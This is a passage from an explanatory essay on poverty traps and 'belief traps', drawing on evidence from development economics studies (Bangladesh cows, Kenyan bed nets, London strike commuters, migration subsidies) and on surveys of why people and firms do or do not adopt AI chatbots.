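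For example, suppose the resting points are $100 and $900 and the threshold is $500. Between $300 and $700, a household's distance from the threshold grows by half each year. Outside that range, its distance from the nearer resting point halves each year. A household that starts with $520 has $530 after one year, $652 after five and $889 after ten. One that starts with $480 has $470, $348 and $111 at the same points. The two households have the same skills and face the same prices, but the gap between them grows from $40 to nearly $780. A gift of $30 to the poorer household at the start would have put it on the path to $900, while a gift of $15 would only have slowed its decline.

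Poverty can also last without a trap. If poor land and low wages keep the whole curve so low that it crosses the line only once, at $100, every household ends up there and the effect of a gift of any size wears off. *Poverty Traps*, a 2026 review of the evidence by Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, reserves the term for cases with at least two resting points, because only then can a single large transfer have permanent effects. People with one low resting point need regular support. They correspond to the informed rejecter, whose use of a tool falls back after any trial.

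### The same curve for beliefs

Daniel's opinion of his chatbot has the same kind of curve. While he rates the chatbot above zero, he uses it, and on average his belief moves towards the true value of one minute. At zero or below, he doesn't use it, and his belief stays the same. The curve therefore follows the 45-degree line up to the threshold at zero, which is the value of the alternative, then jumps above the line and meets it again at one minute.

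Below the threshold, the household keeps losing wealth until it reaches the lower resting point, while Daniel's belief stays where it was when he stopped. The obstacles also differ. The labourer may know exactly what a cow would earn her and still be unable to afford one, whereas Daniel can use the chatbot for free and lacks only evidence that it is worth using.

Luck also plays a larger part for Daniel. The household example had no luck, so starting wealth alone determined the outcome. Luck, including droughts and illness, can move real households across the threshold in either direction, but the trap would exist without it. Among people in Daniel's position, only early luck separates the one in five who stop using the chatbot from the rest. Someone who expects too little to try the tool even once is more like the household with $480, because the starting point alone determines the outcome.

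Being just above the threshold is therefore less safe for a belief than for wealth. The household with $520 will reach $900 unless it suffers some misfortune. If Daniel's belief were barely above zero, he would have a 47% chance of giving up the chatbot at some point, even though it saves him a minute per use.

### What a one-off push should do

A one-off push is temporary help, such as a gift, a free trial or a course. If people have only one resting point, they drift back to it once the help stops, but if they have two, a push that carries them past the threshold keeps them from drifting back. Both theories therefore predict that a large enough push will have a lasting effect. In the poverty trap, the effect lasts because the household can live on what the cow earns while keeping it. In the belief trap, it lasts because people keep what they learned during the trial and go on learning afterwards.

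In the simple example, the long-run effect of a gift to a household jumps once the gift is large enough to lift the household over the threshold. The effect of forced trials instead grows gradually with their number. If someone made Rosa use her chatbot once more and then left her alone, the chance that she would keep using it for good would be about a quarter. After ten forced uses it would be a little over half, and after fifty about 90%.

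The predictions also part over the kind of help:

| One-off help | Effect on a belief trap | Effect on a poverty trap |
|---|---|---|
| Credible information about the tool's value | Can end it | None, if the household already knows |
| Cash | None, if the person can already afford the tool | Ends it if the sum clears the threshold |
| A loan of the tool for a limited time | Can end it, if the person uses the tool enough | Ends it only if the household earns enough meanwhile to buy its own |
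| The tool, with training | Can end it | Ends it if the tool clears the threshold |

The last row is a problem for researchers, because a programme that gives people a cow and teaches them to look after it supplies capital, knowledge and experience together. Lasting effects alone can't show which of these people had lacked. Tests of the separate parts have given mixed answers. *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps* (Karlan, Raswan and Udry, 2026) cites a trial in Ghana in which giving people goats without the rest of the package had no long-run effect. It also cites a programme that offered strong psychological and social support but no lump sum, and did about as well as the full version.

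### The search for a threshold

The best-known evidence for a poverty trap comes from rural Bangladesh. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) follows about 6,000 very poor households for 11 years. In 2007 the development organisation BRAC gave training and an asset worth about $490 to women in about half of these households, in areas chosen at random. Nine in ten chose a cow. Four years later, households that had started with more than about $504 in assets, including the new one, had tended to gain assets, and those that had started with less had tended to lose them. By 2018 the gap between the two groups had widened. In areas without the programme, households' assets tended towards a single, low level.

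Karlan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in seven similar programmes in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan, Peru and another part of Bangladesh, and found no convincing threshold in any of them. They also reanalysed the original data and confirmed that the programme had large average effects, but they dispute the threshold for two reasons.

The threshold that Balboni and colleagues found depends on how they handled households with no assets. They analysed the logarithm of assets, which keeps a few rich households from dominating the average. Zero has no logarithm, and 8.4% of households reported no assets at the four-year survey, so the researchers in effect added 1,000 taka (about $54) to every household's assets. The threshold disappears if one adds 10,000 taka instead, because households at every starting level then gain on average. It also disappears if one adds a single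 taka, because they then all lose.

The other reason is geography. Balboni and colleagues valued each cow at the local price, and nearly half of the households lived where a cow alone cost more than the threshold. Of the 1,549 households that had reported no assets before the programme, 769 counted as above the threshold and 780 below it, only because of where they lived. When Karlan and colleagues analysed areas with cheap and expensive cows separately, the steep part of the S-shaped curve disappeared. Areas with expensive cows may simply have been better places to make a living.

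Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026) replied that the shape of the curve is weak evidence in either direction when households differ. If productive households always gain wealth, unproductive ones always lose it, and the unproductive ones are mostly poor, the average curve can be S-shaped although nobody is in a trap. Many productive households can also hide a real trap among the others. They argue that the better test is to give a random group a one-off push and compare its path with a control group's for many years. In Bangladesh, they note, the paths were still moving apart after 11 years. However, the cows were given out at random, but which recipients ended up above the threshold was not random.

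*How Big Does a "Big Push" Need to Be?* (Assaad, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly varied the size of the push among 3,469 poor households in Egypt. Some received assets worth about $700 with training and other support, some received roughly half as much, and the rest received nothing. If a threshold lay between the two sizes, the full transfer should have set off growth that the half transfer did not. After 40 months, both groups still owned far more than the control group, but wealth had not grown faster after the full transfer than after the half transfer. The design could not detect a threshold below the half transfer, or one as high as the price of a cow, which neither transfer covered.

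The same Egyptian data would have seemed to show a trap if the researchers had studied only one transfer size. Households that were better off beforehand tended to gain more after the transfer, as if they had cleared a threshold. Comparing the randomly assigned transfer sizes showed no such pattern. Comparing keen and reluctant chatbot users could lead to the same mistake, because those who started with a higher opinion of the chatbot may also have work that suits it better. A researcher could avoid this by randomly assigning people to forced trials of different lengths, then recording their use and beliefs long after the trials end. If a belief trap is holding people back, longer trials should leave more of them using the chatbot.

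Kraay and McKenzie (2014), in *Do Poverty Traps Exist?*, doubt that poverty traps are common. The poorest fifth of countries in 1960 grew by 2.2% a year over the next half century, slightly faster than the average of 1.9%, whereas a trap would have kept their incomes flat. Evidence from small businesses also contradicts the idea that people need a large sum to start one. Among 2,200 small firms in Sri Lankan towns, a tenth had started with $100 or less, and a one-off grant to such firms returned about 5% a month on average. Because different kinds of business have different starting costs, people can start small and move up by reinvesting what they earn. Kraay and McKenzie think traps are most likely in remote places with only one way to make a living, such as parts of Ethiopia where herders need perhaps 15 to 20 cattle before they can migrate to better pasture.

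This argument doesn't apply to belief traps. Trying a free chatbot is already the smallest possible step, and Rosa still doesn't take it. Belief traps could therefore be common where poverty traps are rare.

Bandiera and colleagues agree that the clearest evidence of poverty traps comes from simple rural economies and that elsewhere it is inconclusive. They expect any poor population to include some people who are trapped, some who would stay poor even after a large transfer, and some who will recover without help. In one study they review, Edward Jee pooled 27 experiments with nearly 75,000 households in 17 countries. About 59% of households were below their local threshold, but only 25% of all households were trapped, because many of those below it could save their way out or would have ended up poor anyway. An average effect can hide such a minority, so a trial that changes nothing for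 most non-users of a tool could still free a few who had underrated it.

Escaping a real trap may help people less than the word "trap" implies. McKenzie notes in Development Impact's *The dangers of taking theory too literally* that the two stable equilibria in Bangladesh were about $410 and $800, so households that escaped were still poor. Researchers who find a belief trap likewise need to measure how much better off people would be outside it.

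### When a poor person cannot afford a failed trial

The two traps can combine when a trial risks a large loss. In the earlier example of a tool worth either +10 or −1 per use, a forward-looking user tries it if she thinks it has at least a 1 in 101 chance of being good. Now suppose the tool is a new seed and a failed harvest would leave the farmer's children hungry, so that a loss of 1 is as bad for her as a loss of 50 would otherwise be. She should plant it only if she thinks it has at least a 1 in 3 chance of being good.

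If she puts the chance at 20%, she expects the seed to beat her old one on average but still doesn't plant it. Strictly, she isn't in a belief trap, because she doesn't underrate the seed. But without planting it she gets no evidence about it, and while she is poor she can't risk trying it. Cash or insurance could free her by making a failure survivable, even though neither would give her any information about the seed.

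Farmers do hold back for this reason. Bandiera and colleagues cite research in Ethiopia in which the risk of going short of food discouraged farmers from using profitable fertiliser. In Bangladesh, BRAC told some households before planting that they could borrow money if a flood came. These households invested more, and their agricultural production rose by 19%, although only 3% to 5% took the loan. These studies show that protection against loss leads poor farmers to take more risks, but they did not measure whether the farmers' beliefs about new methods changed.

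### When the belief is about one's own prospects

Beliefs can also keep people poor directly. Someone who expects little from life may save and invest little, and so achieve little. In 2016 the economists Patricio Dalton, Sayantan Ghosal and Anandi Mani proposed a model of this aspiration trap. In the model, both rich and poor people fail to foresee that effort now would raise their aspirations later. Poverty makes this mistake more damaging, so poor people are more likely to settle for low effort and low aspirations. Under certain conditions, raising their aspirations would be enough to free them from the trap, without giving them money.

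In a theory the economist Thomas Piketty published in 1995, families learn from their own history how much success depends on effort. Suppose a poor family's children have a 30% chance of doing well if the family makes little effort and a 50% chance if it makes a great effort. A family that thinks effort makes no difference will make little, and about 30% of its children will do well, as it expected. A family that believes in effort will see about 50% succeed and also feel confirmed. Because testing the other belief requires a sacrifice, equally rational families can disagree permanently. Unlike Rosa, the first family keeps getting results, but they fit both beliefs, just as the sales of McLennan's seller fit both possible demand curves.

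Seeing how others have fared can break this pattern. Bandiera and colleagues describe an experiment in rural Ethiopia that introduced people to successful role models. Six months later, participants had higher aspirations, saved more and enrolled more of their children in school than a control group. A trial in Kenya compared a workshop on aspirations with a large cash transfer. The workshop alone raised investment and living standards, but it added nothing for people who also received the cash. Bandiera and colleagues suggest that better economic conditions may raise aspirations by themselves. If so, cash can also change beliefs, so a lasting response to it does not prove that people lacked only money.

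## Does one trial change behaviour for good? Evidence from farming, health, migration and commuting

If Rosa kept using her chatbot after a forced trial, we would naturally conclude that the trial had corrected her belief. A field study can support that conclusion only if researchers choose at random who is encouraged to try the technology, the encouragement persuades people who would not otherwise have tried it, and the researchers follow both groups until any novelty has worn off.

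Even then, people may carry on for reasons other than a corrected belief:

- They have become better at using the tool.
- They have formed a habit.
- The trial has left them with something that makes the next use cheaper, such as equipment or a useful contact.
- They earned money during the trial and can now afford what they already wanted.

Skill, equipment and contacts gained during a trial raise the tool's true value to the user. Someone who keeps using the tool afterwards may therefore have been right to have a low opinion of it before the trial.

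### A strike that closed the usual route

In February 2014 a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used the travel-card records of 18,113 people who had travelled every weekday morning over about four weeks to check whether commuters returned to their old routes when the stations reopened. The later published version, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), came to the same conclusion with data on nearly 100,000 commuters, by the economist Ormerod's count in *Mind the gap*.

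Most commuters went back to their usual journey after the strike, but some did not. The 2015 version focuses on 6,946 people who had made the same journey on all ten working days sampled before the strike. On the last working day in the data, the share making something other than their usual journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed their journey during the strike than among the rest. The difference is 2.6 points when commuters are instead grouped by whether the strike closed a station at either end of their usual journey.

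The true effect probably lies between these figures. Commuters were not assigned to the two groups at random, and some of those who changed their journey during the strike may simply like trying new things, which would make 5.4 points too high. The 2.6-point estimate avoids this problem because station closures did not depend on commuters' temperament, but it is probably too low because it treats people who lost only a connecting station as unaffected. The records end eight days after the stations reopened, so they show that people kept a new route for a week, but we can only guess whether they kept it for years.

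Mistaken beliefs explain the switching well. The Underground map shows the order of stations but distorts the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, yet many people take the 20-second train ride between them. Affected commuters were more likely to switch if they lived or worked where the map is more distorted. Habit is a weaker explanation, because two days is a short time to form one. After the strike, some commuters also alternated between the old and new routes, apparently to compare them, before settling on one.

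This is close to a pure belief trap. Anyone could have tried another route on any morning, but travelling the usual one taught people nothing about the others. Larcom and colleagues conclude that people experiment too little. Affected commuters saved about 40 seconds a day on average, which the researchers value at about £380 over four years. A forward-looking commuter would therefore have tried the most promising new route for a day unless the trial cost more than that. However, this calculation assumes that commuters had an accurate idea of how much they might gain. If they thought a better route was very unlikely, staying put was reasonable given their beliefs, though still a mistake.

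Forcing everyone to experiment was a crude way to help the few who benefited. About one affected commuter in twenty found a better route, while the rest only lost time, and journeys on the strike days took 4.5 minutes longer on average. Larcom and colleagues calculate that the strike was still worthwhile overall if each person who switched gained at least 37 seconds a day, and the average gain was about 40 seconds even with non-switchers included. The calculation leaves out people who stayed at home on both strike days.

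### A bus fare to the city

Each autumn, before the rice harvest, work becomes scarce in the Rangpur region of north-western Bangladesh and many families go hungry. Jobs are available in nearby towns, but only about a third of poor households send anyone. Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014), in *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology*, tested ways to encourage migration. In 2008 they randomly divided 100 villages, with 19 poor households in each, into four groups. The first group was offered a grant of $8.50, slightly more than a return bus fare, if someone in the household migrated. The second was offered the same sum as an interest-free loan, the third received only information about jobs and wages, and the fourth received nothing.

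Information alone had no effect. The payments raised the share of households that sent a migrant from 36% to 58%, and the families of people who left because of the payment spent 30% to 35% more on food and other goods. Bryan and colleagues then stopped paying. A year later, 47% of households in the villages that had received payments sent a migrant, against 38% elsewhere. In 2011 the figures were 39% and 32%, although that survey covered a different, milder lean season. Roughly 40% of the 2008 increase therefore remained a year later, and about a third after two and a half years.

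These results seem to fit a belief trap, but the first trip may itself have made later trips more worthwhile. Among people who had received a payment in 2008 and migrated in 2011, 60% went back to the same employer. A typical employer in Dhaka, the capital, rents out rickshaws and has to trust a stranger with a valuable vehicle. Once a migrant has earned that trust, he gains more from the next trip than from the first. His low expectations before he first left may therefore have been accurate for someone without a contact.

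Fear of a disastrous first trip probably mattered too. Without the payment, a failed trip could have left some families with too little to eat, as a failed harvest could for a farmer trying a new seed. In 2011 the researchers offered a loan that people had to repay only if rainfall in Bogra, one of the destinations, stayed within limits, since heavy rain reduces demand for outdoor work. This insured loan raised migration by about 14 percentage points, roughly as much as an ordinary loan for the journey. It appeared to work best for people the researchers had steered to Bogra in 2008, because it covered more of their risk, but that difference could be due to chance.

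Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that risk does not fully explain their results. Household incomes vary so much that most families would sometimes have had enough money for the fare. In their model, families save up and try migration fairly quickly, so hardly any would have been left for the experiment to influence. The model matches the data only if people are implausibly averse to risk. They consider imperfect information, departures from rational choice and obstacles to saving as possible explanations, but lack the data to choose between them.

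Later attempts to expand the programme had mixed results. A replication in 2014–2016 confirmed the original findings, according to a policy brief from ResilienceLinks (2019). In 2017 the charity Evidence Action took part in a far larger version, which offered subsidies to more than 150,000 households (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2019, *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh*). Loan offers raised migration by 25 to 40 percentage points in the pilots but by only 12 at scale, according to Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*. They attribute much of the decline to the staff who delivered the loans, who systematically picked households that would have sent a migrant anyway.

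Evidence Action closed the programme but stressed that it was not claiming that migration subsidies do not work. The failure is weak evidence for or against belief traps, because when a push gets few new people to try something, researchers cannot learn how trying it would have affected what people did next.

### Cheap bed nets and the price people remember

Development workers often worry that after a temporary subsidy, people may treat the low price as normal and refuse to pay more later, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If anchoring is strong, a free trial could correct people's beliefs about a product and still lower its sales.

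Dupas (2014), in *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, tested this with a new kind of mosquito net in western Kenya. The net was sturdier and more comfortable than older ones, and its insecticide lasted four to five years. Each of 1,120 households received a voucher with a randomly chosen price between zero and $3.80, about two days' wages for a farm labourer. A year later, Dupas offered the households in four of the six study areas another net at a uniform price of $2.30.

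At first, only 7% of households bought the net at $3.80, but 98% took it when it was free, and those who had paid less were no less likely to use it. A year later, about 14% of the households that had first faced a price above $0.75 bought a net at $2.30, and the share was about 7 percentage points higher among those that had first faced $0.75 or less. This difference is only borderline statistically significant, but the data rule out a drop in later purchases of more than a few points. Many of the households that had faced a low price were buying a second net while their first was still good, so the comparison probably understates how much their opinion of the net had improved.

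Dupas then estimated a model that separates learning from anchoring, and found a large learning effect and no anchoring. Survey answers fit this result. About 90% of those who had bought the first net thought it better than their earlier nets, mostly mentioning its comfort, sturdiness and protection from illness. People can judge comfort after one night but need much longer to notice fewer bouts of malaria. The share who mentioned health rose from 26% after two months to 40% after a year.

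Sellers' beliefs can also block a trial. Dupas offered the net to 23 local shops, and none would pay more than $1.50 wholesale because they feared nobody would buy it. With no shop stocking the net, households with a low opinion of it could not try it and correct that opinion.

### Farmers who carried on at a loss

A new seed often pays only if the farmer plants and feeds it correctly, and he has to find out how. The economists Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig studied this problem in 1995 with data on Indian farmers who took up high-yielding seeds during the Green Revolution. In their model, often called the target-input model,

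profit = k − (θ − x)²

where x is how much of an input such as fertiliser the farmer uses, θ is the best amount, and k is the profit he would make if he used exactly that amount. A farmer who doesn't know θ does best to use his best guess. His expected loss is then equal to the variance of his belief about θ.

Suppose this variance is 4 at first, and that each season of use gives a signal about θ whose variance is also 4. His expected loss is 4 in the first season, 2 in the second and about 1.3 in the third. If his old seed reliably earns k − 3, he should expect the new seed to earn less than the old one in the first season and more in every later one. A myopic farmer won't plant it. He is not in a belief trap, because he is right to expect the new seed to earn him less this year. But persuading him to plant it for one season would be enough to change his behaviour, just as it would for a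 farmer who was in a belief trap.

Laajaj and Macours (2024), in *The Complexity of Multidimensional Learning in Agriculture*, saw farmers accept such a loss. They studied ten farmers in each of 96 villages in western Kenya. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, agronomists set up a small trial on each farmer's land for three consecutive seasons. The farmer did the work and could compare six subplots with different combinations of seeds, fertilisers and other inputs. The trial plots took up about 1% of a typical farmer's land, so any change in profit came almost entirely from what farmers did on the rest.

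In the first season, farmers in the trial villages earned less on their own fields than farmers elsewhere. Yet they used more and more of the new inputs and methods, and continued to do so after the trials ended. Their profits gradually recovered. By the fifth season, less skilled farmers were earning more than similar farmers in the other villages, but highly skilled farmers still were not. The statistical evidence for both the early loss and the late gain is fairly weak, and the fifth-season figures come from only half of the trial villages. The upward trend in the effect on profits is more certain.

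Laajaj and Macours think that farmers lost money at first because the inputs interact. A farmer who changes his seed may also have to change his spacing, fertiliser and weeding, and he makes new mistakes until he finds the right combination. The trials did increase such mistakes, especially among the skilled farmers who experimented most. Laajaj and Macours cite a study of similar mistakes in India, where farmers lost money on cotton genetically modified to resist pests because they did not realise that they could use less pesticide.

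These farmers' expectations of the yield gain from the new inputs hardly rose during the three trial seasons, so good results do not explain why they carried on. A person who judges a tool by the first results would have given up. Forward-looking users would be expected to continue, but the farmers may also have trusted the agronomists, since they might reasonably assume that experts had chosen the inputs for a reason. Agronomists also visited several times each season, whereas a person who tries a new tool alone gets no such visits.

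### Learning from the neighbours

In the target-input model, neighbours can spare a farmer the costly first season. If three of them have each grown the new seed for a season and report what they learned, the variance of his belief starts at 1 instead of 4, and he earns more from the first season than he would with his old seed. Foster and Rosenzweig found that Indian farmers' profits from the new seeds rose with their neighbours' experience as well as their own. Timothy Conley and Christopher Udry (2010) studied farmers in Ghana who were new to growing pineapples, and asked them whom they talked to about farming. Farmers changed their fertiliser use towards that of contacts who had done unexpectedly well. They did not do this with maize and cassava, which they already knew how to grow.

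Neighbours who use a tool can also free someone from a belief trap. Dupas found that households in Kenya were more likely to buy the new bed net in the first round if more of the households around them had received a large subsidy. The chance of buying rose by 22 percentage points if all the neighbours in the study had received a large subsidy.

Other people's results are useful only if they help predict one's own. In Bangladesh, people whose friends had migrated in 2008 were no more likely to migrate the next year, which makes sense if each migrant has to win an employer's trust himself. In the Kenyan trials, farmers who tested maize learned about the inputs their neighbours tested on soya, and vice versa, but they rarely went on to use them. Highly skilled farmers tended to adopt the inputs that had worked on their own trial plots, but less skilled farmers' choices showed no link to their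 trial results. The less skilled knew more about what skilled farmers were using than about what other less skilled farmers were, and they took up new inputs one or two seasons after the skilled farmers did.

That delay could mean they were learning from others or avoiding the cost of experimenting. The forward-looking colleague who expects someone else to try a tool first has the same reason to wait. Foster and Rosenzweig concluded that farmers did not fully take into account how much their own experience would help the rest of the village. In 2006 Oriana Bandiera and Imran Rasul reported evidence consistent with such waiting from northern Mozambique, where farmers had the chance to grow sunflowers. Each additional adopter a farmer knew made them more likely to adopt the crop if they knew few adopters, but less likely if they already knew many.

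Waiting delays learning, but neighbours can also mislead each other. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that people who see others' choices but not the results can all make the same mistake. Suppose a tool is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person has a private hint that is right two times in three. People decide in turn, following their own hint if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the tool is good but the first two people have misleading hints, both decline it. The third sees two refusals, which outweigh a single favourable hint, and also declines. Everyone after that is in the same position and declines too.

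With these numbers, the whole group rejects a good tool one time in five, even though nobody has reasoned badly and the combined hints of a large group would have revealed the truth. The later refusals add no evidence, so everyone's low opinion rests on only two hints, and one person who uses the tool and shows the others a few good results can correct it. Even people who see each other's results can settle on the worse product, as in Banihashem and colleagues' model.

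Learning between neighbours also complicates experiments. Dupas randomised prices by household, so households facing high prices could learn from neighbours who had received cheap nets, which would make the effect of the subsidy look smaller. Bryan and colleagues, and Laajaj and Macours, avoided most of this problem by assigning each village as a whole to one group.

### When people are right to stay away

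When many people don't use a new tool that would help people on average, some of them may be in a belief trap, but others may be right not to use it because the gains vary from person to person. Suppose a seed would earn 40% of farmers an extra 10 and cost the rest 2, and each farmer already knows which group they are in. The average gain would be 2.8, but only that 40% should use the seed. Persuading the others to try it would teach them nothing new.

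Tavneet Suri (2011), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, argued that this is largely why many Kenyan farmers do not grow hybrid maize, although it raises profits on average. Suri estimated that the farmers whose yields would rise most did not use hybrids, but they tended to live where poor infrastructure made the seed expensive to get. Others gained less and used it, and those who switched in and out from year to year gained almost nothing. If Suri is right, most farmers had judged correctly. The estimates come from records of what farmers planted and harvested, not from a randomised trial, so like the models of chatbot use, they depend on assumptions about how farmers who use the seed differ from those who do not.

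Farmers' low opinions of a technology can also be accurate, because the goods on sale are poor. Tessa Bold and colleagues (2017) bought fertiliser and hybrid maize seed from shops in Uganda and tested them. On average, about 30% of the nitrogen was missing from the fertiliser, and less than half of the seed was genuine. They estimated that farmers would lose money on goods of this quality but earn a return of more than 80% on genuine ones. Other tests in East Africa found much better fertiliser, so the problem may vary by place and product, but where it exists, distrust is not misattribution. A forced trial with genuine seed would mislead farmers in such places, because they would come to think highly of hybrids and then be disappointed by the seed from their local shop.

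Experience can also lower demand, as Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel found in a 2007 study of a deworming programme in Kenyan schools. When the programme introduced a small fee for the drug, which had been free, the share of children who took it fell from 75% to 19%. The study had no comparison group of families who faced the fee without first having had free treatment. Dupas suspects that more than 19% of such families would have paid, because they would not have learned from free treatment that the drug was not worth the cost to them.

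This judgement could be accurate even though the programme was valuable, because worms spread from person to person and much of the benefit of treating one child goes to other children. Kremer and Miguel also found that families with more friends at schools that had started treatment early were less likely to take the drug. They had staggered the start between schools, so these friendships gave a fairly clean test of what people learn from each other. The bed nets may also have benefited neighbours. In Dupas's second round, households with more subsidised neighbours were less likely to buy, possibly because there was less malaria around them, though the evidence for this is weak.

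In such cases a subsidy may be justified for as long as people need the product, because using it protects others. A one-off push is the wrong remedy because people have no mistaken belief to correct.

| Case | The push | What happened after it ended | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| London commuters | A two-day strike | 2.6 to 5.4 points more people on a new route a week later | Corrected beliefs about routes |
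| Seasonal migrants in Bangladesh | The price of a bus fare, as a grant or loan | Migration 9 points higher after a year and 7 points higher in 2011 | Contacts with employers, and help with a risky first trip |
| Bed nets in Kenya | A large discount on one net | About 7 points more people bought a net a year later | Learning about the net, with weak statistical support |
| Trial plots in Kenya | Three seasons of guided trials | Use of new inputs kept rising although profits had first fallen | Growing skill, and perhaps trust in the agronomists |
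| Deworming in Kenya | Free treatment at school | Use fell from 75% to 19% when a fee began | Little private benefit, though without a comparison group |

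## Can information, free access, training or better versions bring people back to AI tools?

Kenyan households needed a cheap bed net, and Bangladeshi families needed a bus fare, before they could try something new. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, yet half of American adults do not use one. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that use fell with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those aged 65 or over. Most non-users have therefore either passed up the chance to try a chatbot for free or tried one and stopped.

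### How many people have stopped?

Few surveys separate people who stopped from people who never started. Gottfried and colleagues asked whether people ever use a chatbot, so someone who gave up in 2023 can give the same answer as someone who never opened one. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) comes closer. It reports a survey of 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists, accountants and software developers, conducted between November 2023 and January 2024. Of these workers, 41% had used ChatGPT for work, but only 29% had done so in the previous two weeks. So about three in ten of those who had tried it at work had not used it recently. Fewer than that had given up, because occasional users can go two weeks without needing it.

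Figures on firms have the same gap. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. By the second quarter of 2026 it was just over 21%, according to TechInformed, a trade publication. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) gives 10% for a survey in October 2025, but much of the increase since then may come from a change in the question. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Bureau had asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and in November 2025 it widened this to any business function.

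AI use among firms with more than 250 employees fell from just under 14% to 12% in the summer of 2025, according to ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*. That net drop could mean that two firms in a hundred stopped and none started, or that five stopped and three started. The Census Bureau could find out how many stopped, because it surveys each business every 12 weeks for a year, but only about 10% of businesses answered its latest detailed AI questions, asked from November 2025 to February 2026.

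Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while in 23% of firms, workers used it for their tasks. At least one firm in twenty therefore had workers using AI that the firm had not adopted, so these employees were seeing evidence about the tool while their managers had seen none.

Firms' stated reasons for not using AI are as ambiguous as those of individuals. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Census study, found that firms not using AI most often said it did not apply to their business. A roofing company that says this may be right, or it may never have considered using AI for its invoices. Other people cut back for reasons unrelated to usefulness. *Rise of the AI refuseniks* (Nield, 2026) reports a survey in which people who were losing enthusiasm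 for AI mentioned privacy and the fear of becoming dependent on it. The article's publisher ran the survey itself, so it is weak evidence of how common such worries are.

### Information that changes beliefs but not use

If people stay away from a tool only because they have a low opinion of it, credible good news about it should bring some of them back. One more typical result would have brought Rosa back to her chatbot, so a report she trusted, giving the average result for many similar users, should do at least as much.

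Humlum and Vestergaard used their survey to test whether information changes workers' use of ChatGPT. They listed six typical tasks for each occupation and asked workers which ones ChatGPT could help them finish in half the time. A randomly chosen group then saw experts' assessments of the same tasks. These workers moved their estimates towards the experts' and still held the new beliefs two weeks later. Their intentions to use ChatGPT hardly changed, and their actual use over those two weeks did not change.

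The survey also shows that good news about time savings had little pessimism to correct. Workers who had never used ChatGPT thought it could halve the time for 30.6% of tasks, close to the 32.6% estimated by those who had. Yet for tasks where they expected this saving, workers who had never used ChatGPT planned to use it within two weeks in only 3.3% of cases, compared with 36.3% for those who had used it. Pessimism about time savings was therefore not the main reason Danish workers stayed away.

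When Humlum and Vestergaard asked why people would not use a tool that could halve their working time, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted it. Fewer than 9% feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Journalists and teachers also said it would make their jobs less enjoyable. Someone who enjoys writing and would rather spend an hour on a letter than ten minutes correcting a machine's draft may have no mistaken belief, because the value of using the tool depends on the pleasure lost as well as the time saved.

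The reported need for training may itself reflect a belief trap. ChatGPT takes no special technical skill to use, and workers who had tried it were 28% less likely to report needing training. Some people may be underrating their ability to use the tool, just as underconfident rice farmers doubt their own knowledge, and would discover this only by using it. However, confident people may have been more likely to try ChatGPT in the first place, which would produce the same difference.

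In a more recent experiment, reported in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a premium chatbot, worth $60, for their child. All the parents read that AI improves students' writing while they use it. About half also read that students in a field experiment scored nearly 20% lower on a mathematics test after losing access to AI. This second message lowered parents' beliefs about AI's effect on thinking skills by 0.44 standard deviations, a large shift, but barely changed how much they would pay.

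Other families' choices mattered much more. Parents stated how much they would pay if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. They offered about $11 more at 80% than at 20%, an increase of over 60%. In follow-up experiments, hearing about other users barely changed what parents thought of AI's quality, so Bursztyn and colleagues attribute the increase to parents' fear that their child would fall behind.

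In both studies, the information changed one belief, but the Danish workers' choices also depended on training and employers' rules, and the parents' choices depended on competition between children. The results are strong evidence that a fact sheet about time savings or risks will not change use much on its own, but weaker evidence that belief traps are rare. The Danish average covers everyone who saw the experts' views, including people who already used ChatGPT, so a small group of trapped workers could have responded without changing the average noticeably.

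### Free access and a disappointing pilot

Some people will not look at an AI tool even when it is offered to them for free. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants did a written work task, some with an AI assistant and some without. Afterwards, the researchers offered those who had worked without it a tutorial and a look at the same task with the assistant switched on. Only 62% were interested. The share was almost the same among less educated (61%) and more educated people (63%), so a difference in curiosity would not explain an education gap in use in this group.

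Workplaces can go further by giving everyone the tool for long enough to learn from it. In 2025 North Carolina's transport department gave about 175 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Excel and other office programs, for eight weeks. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, surveyed the employees before any training or access and again in the final week. Before the pilot, 81% had used Copilot rarely or never. The table gives the average scores, out of five, for the 124 people who gave usable answers to both surveys.

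| What employees rated | Before | After eight weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.85 | 3.62 | −0.23 |
| Ease of use | 3.60 | 3.69 | +0.09 |
| Intention to use it | 3.80 | 3.88 | +0.08 |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.24 | +0.04 |

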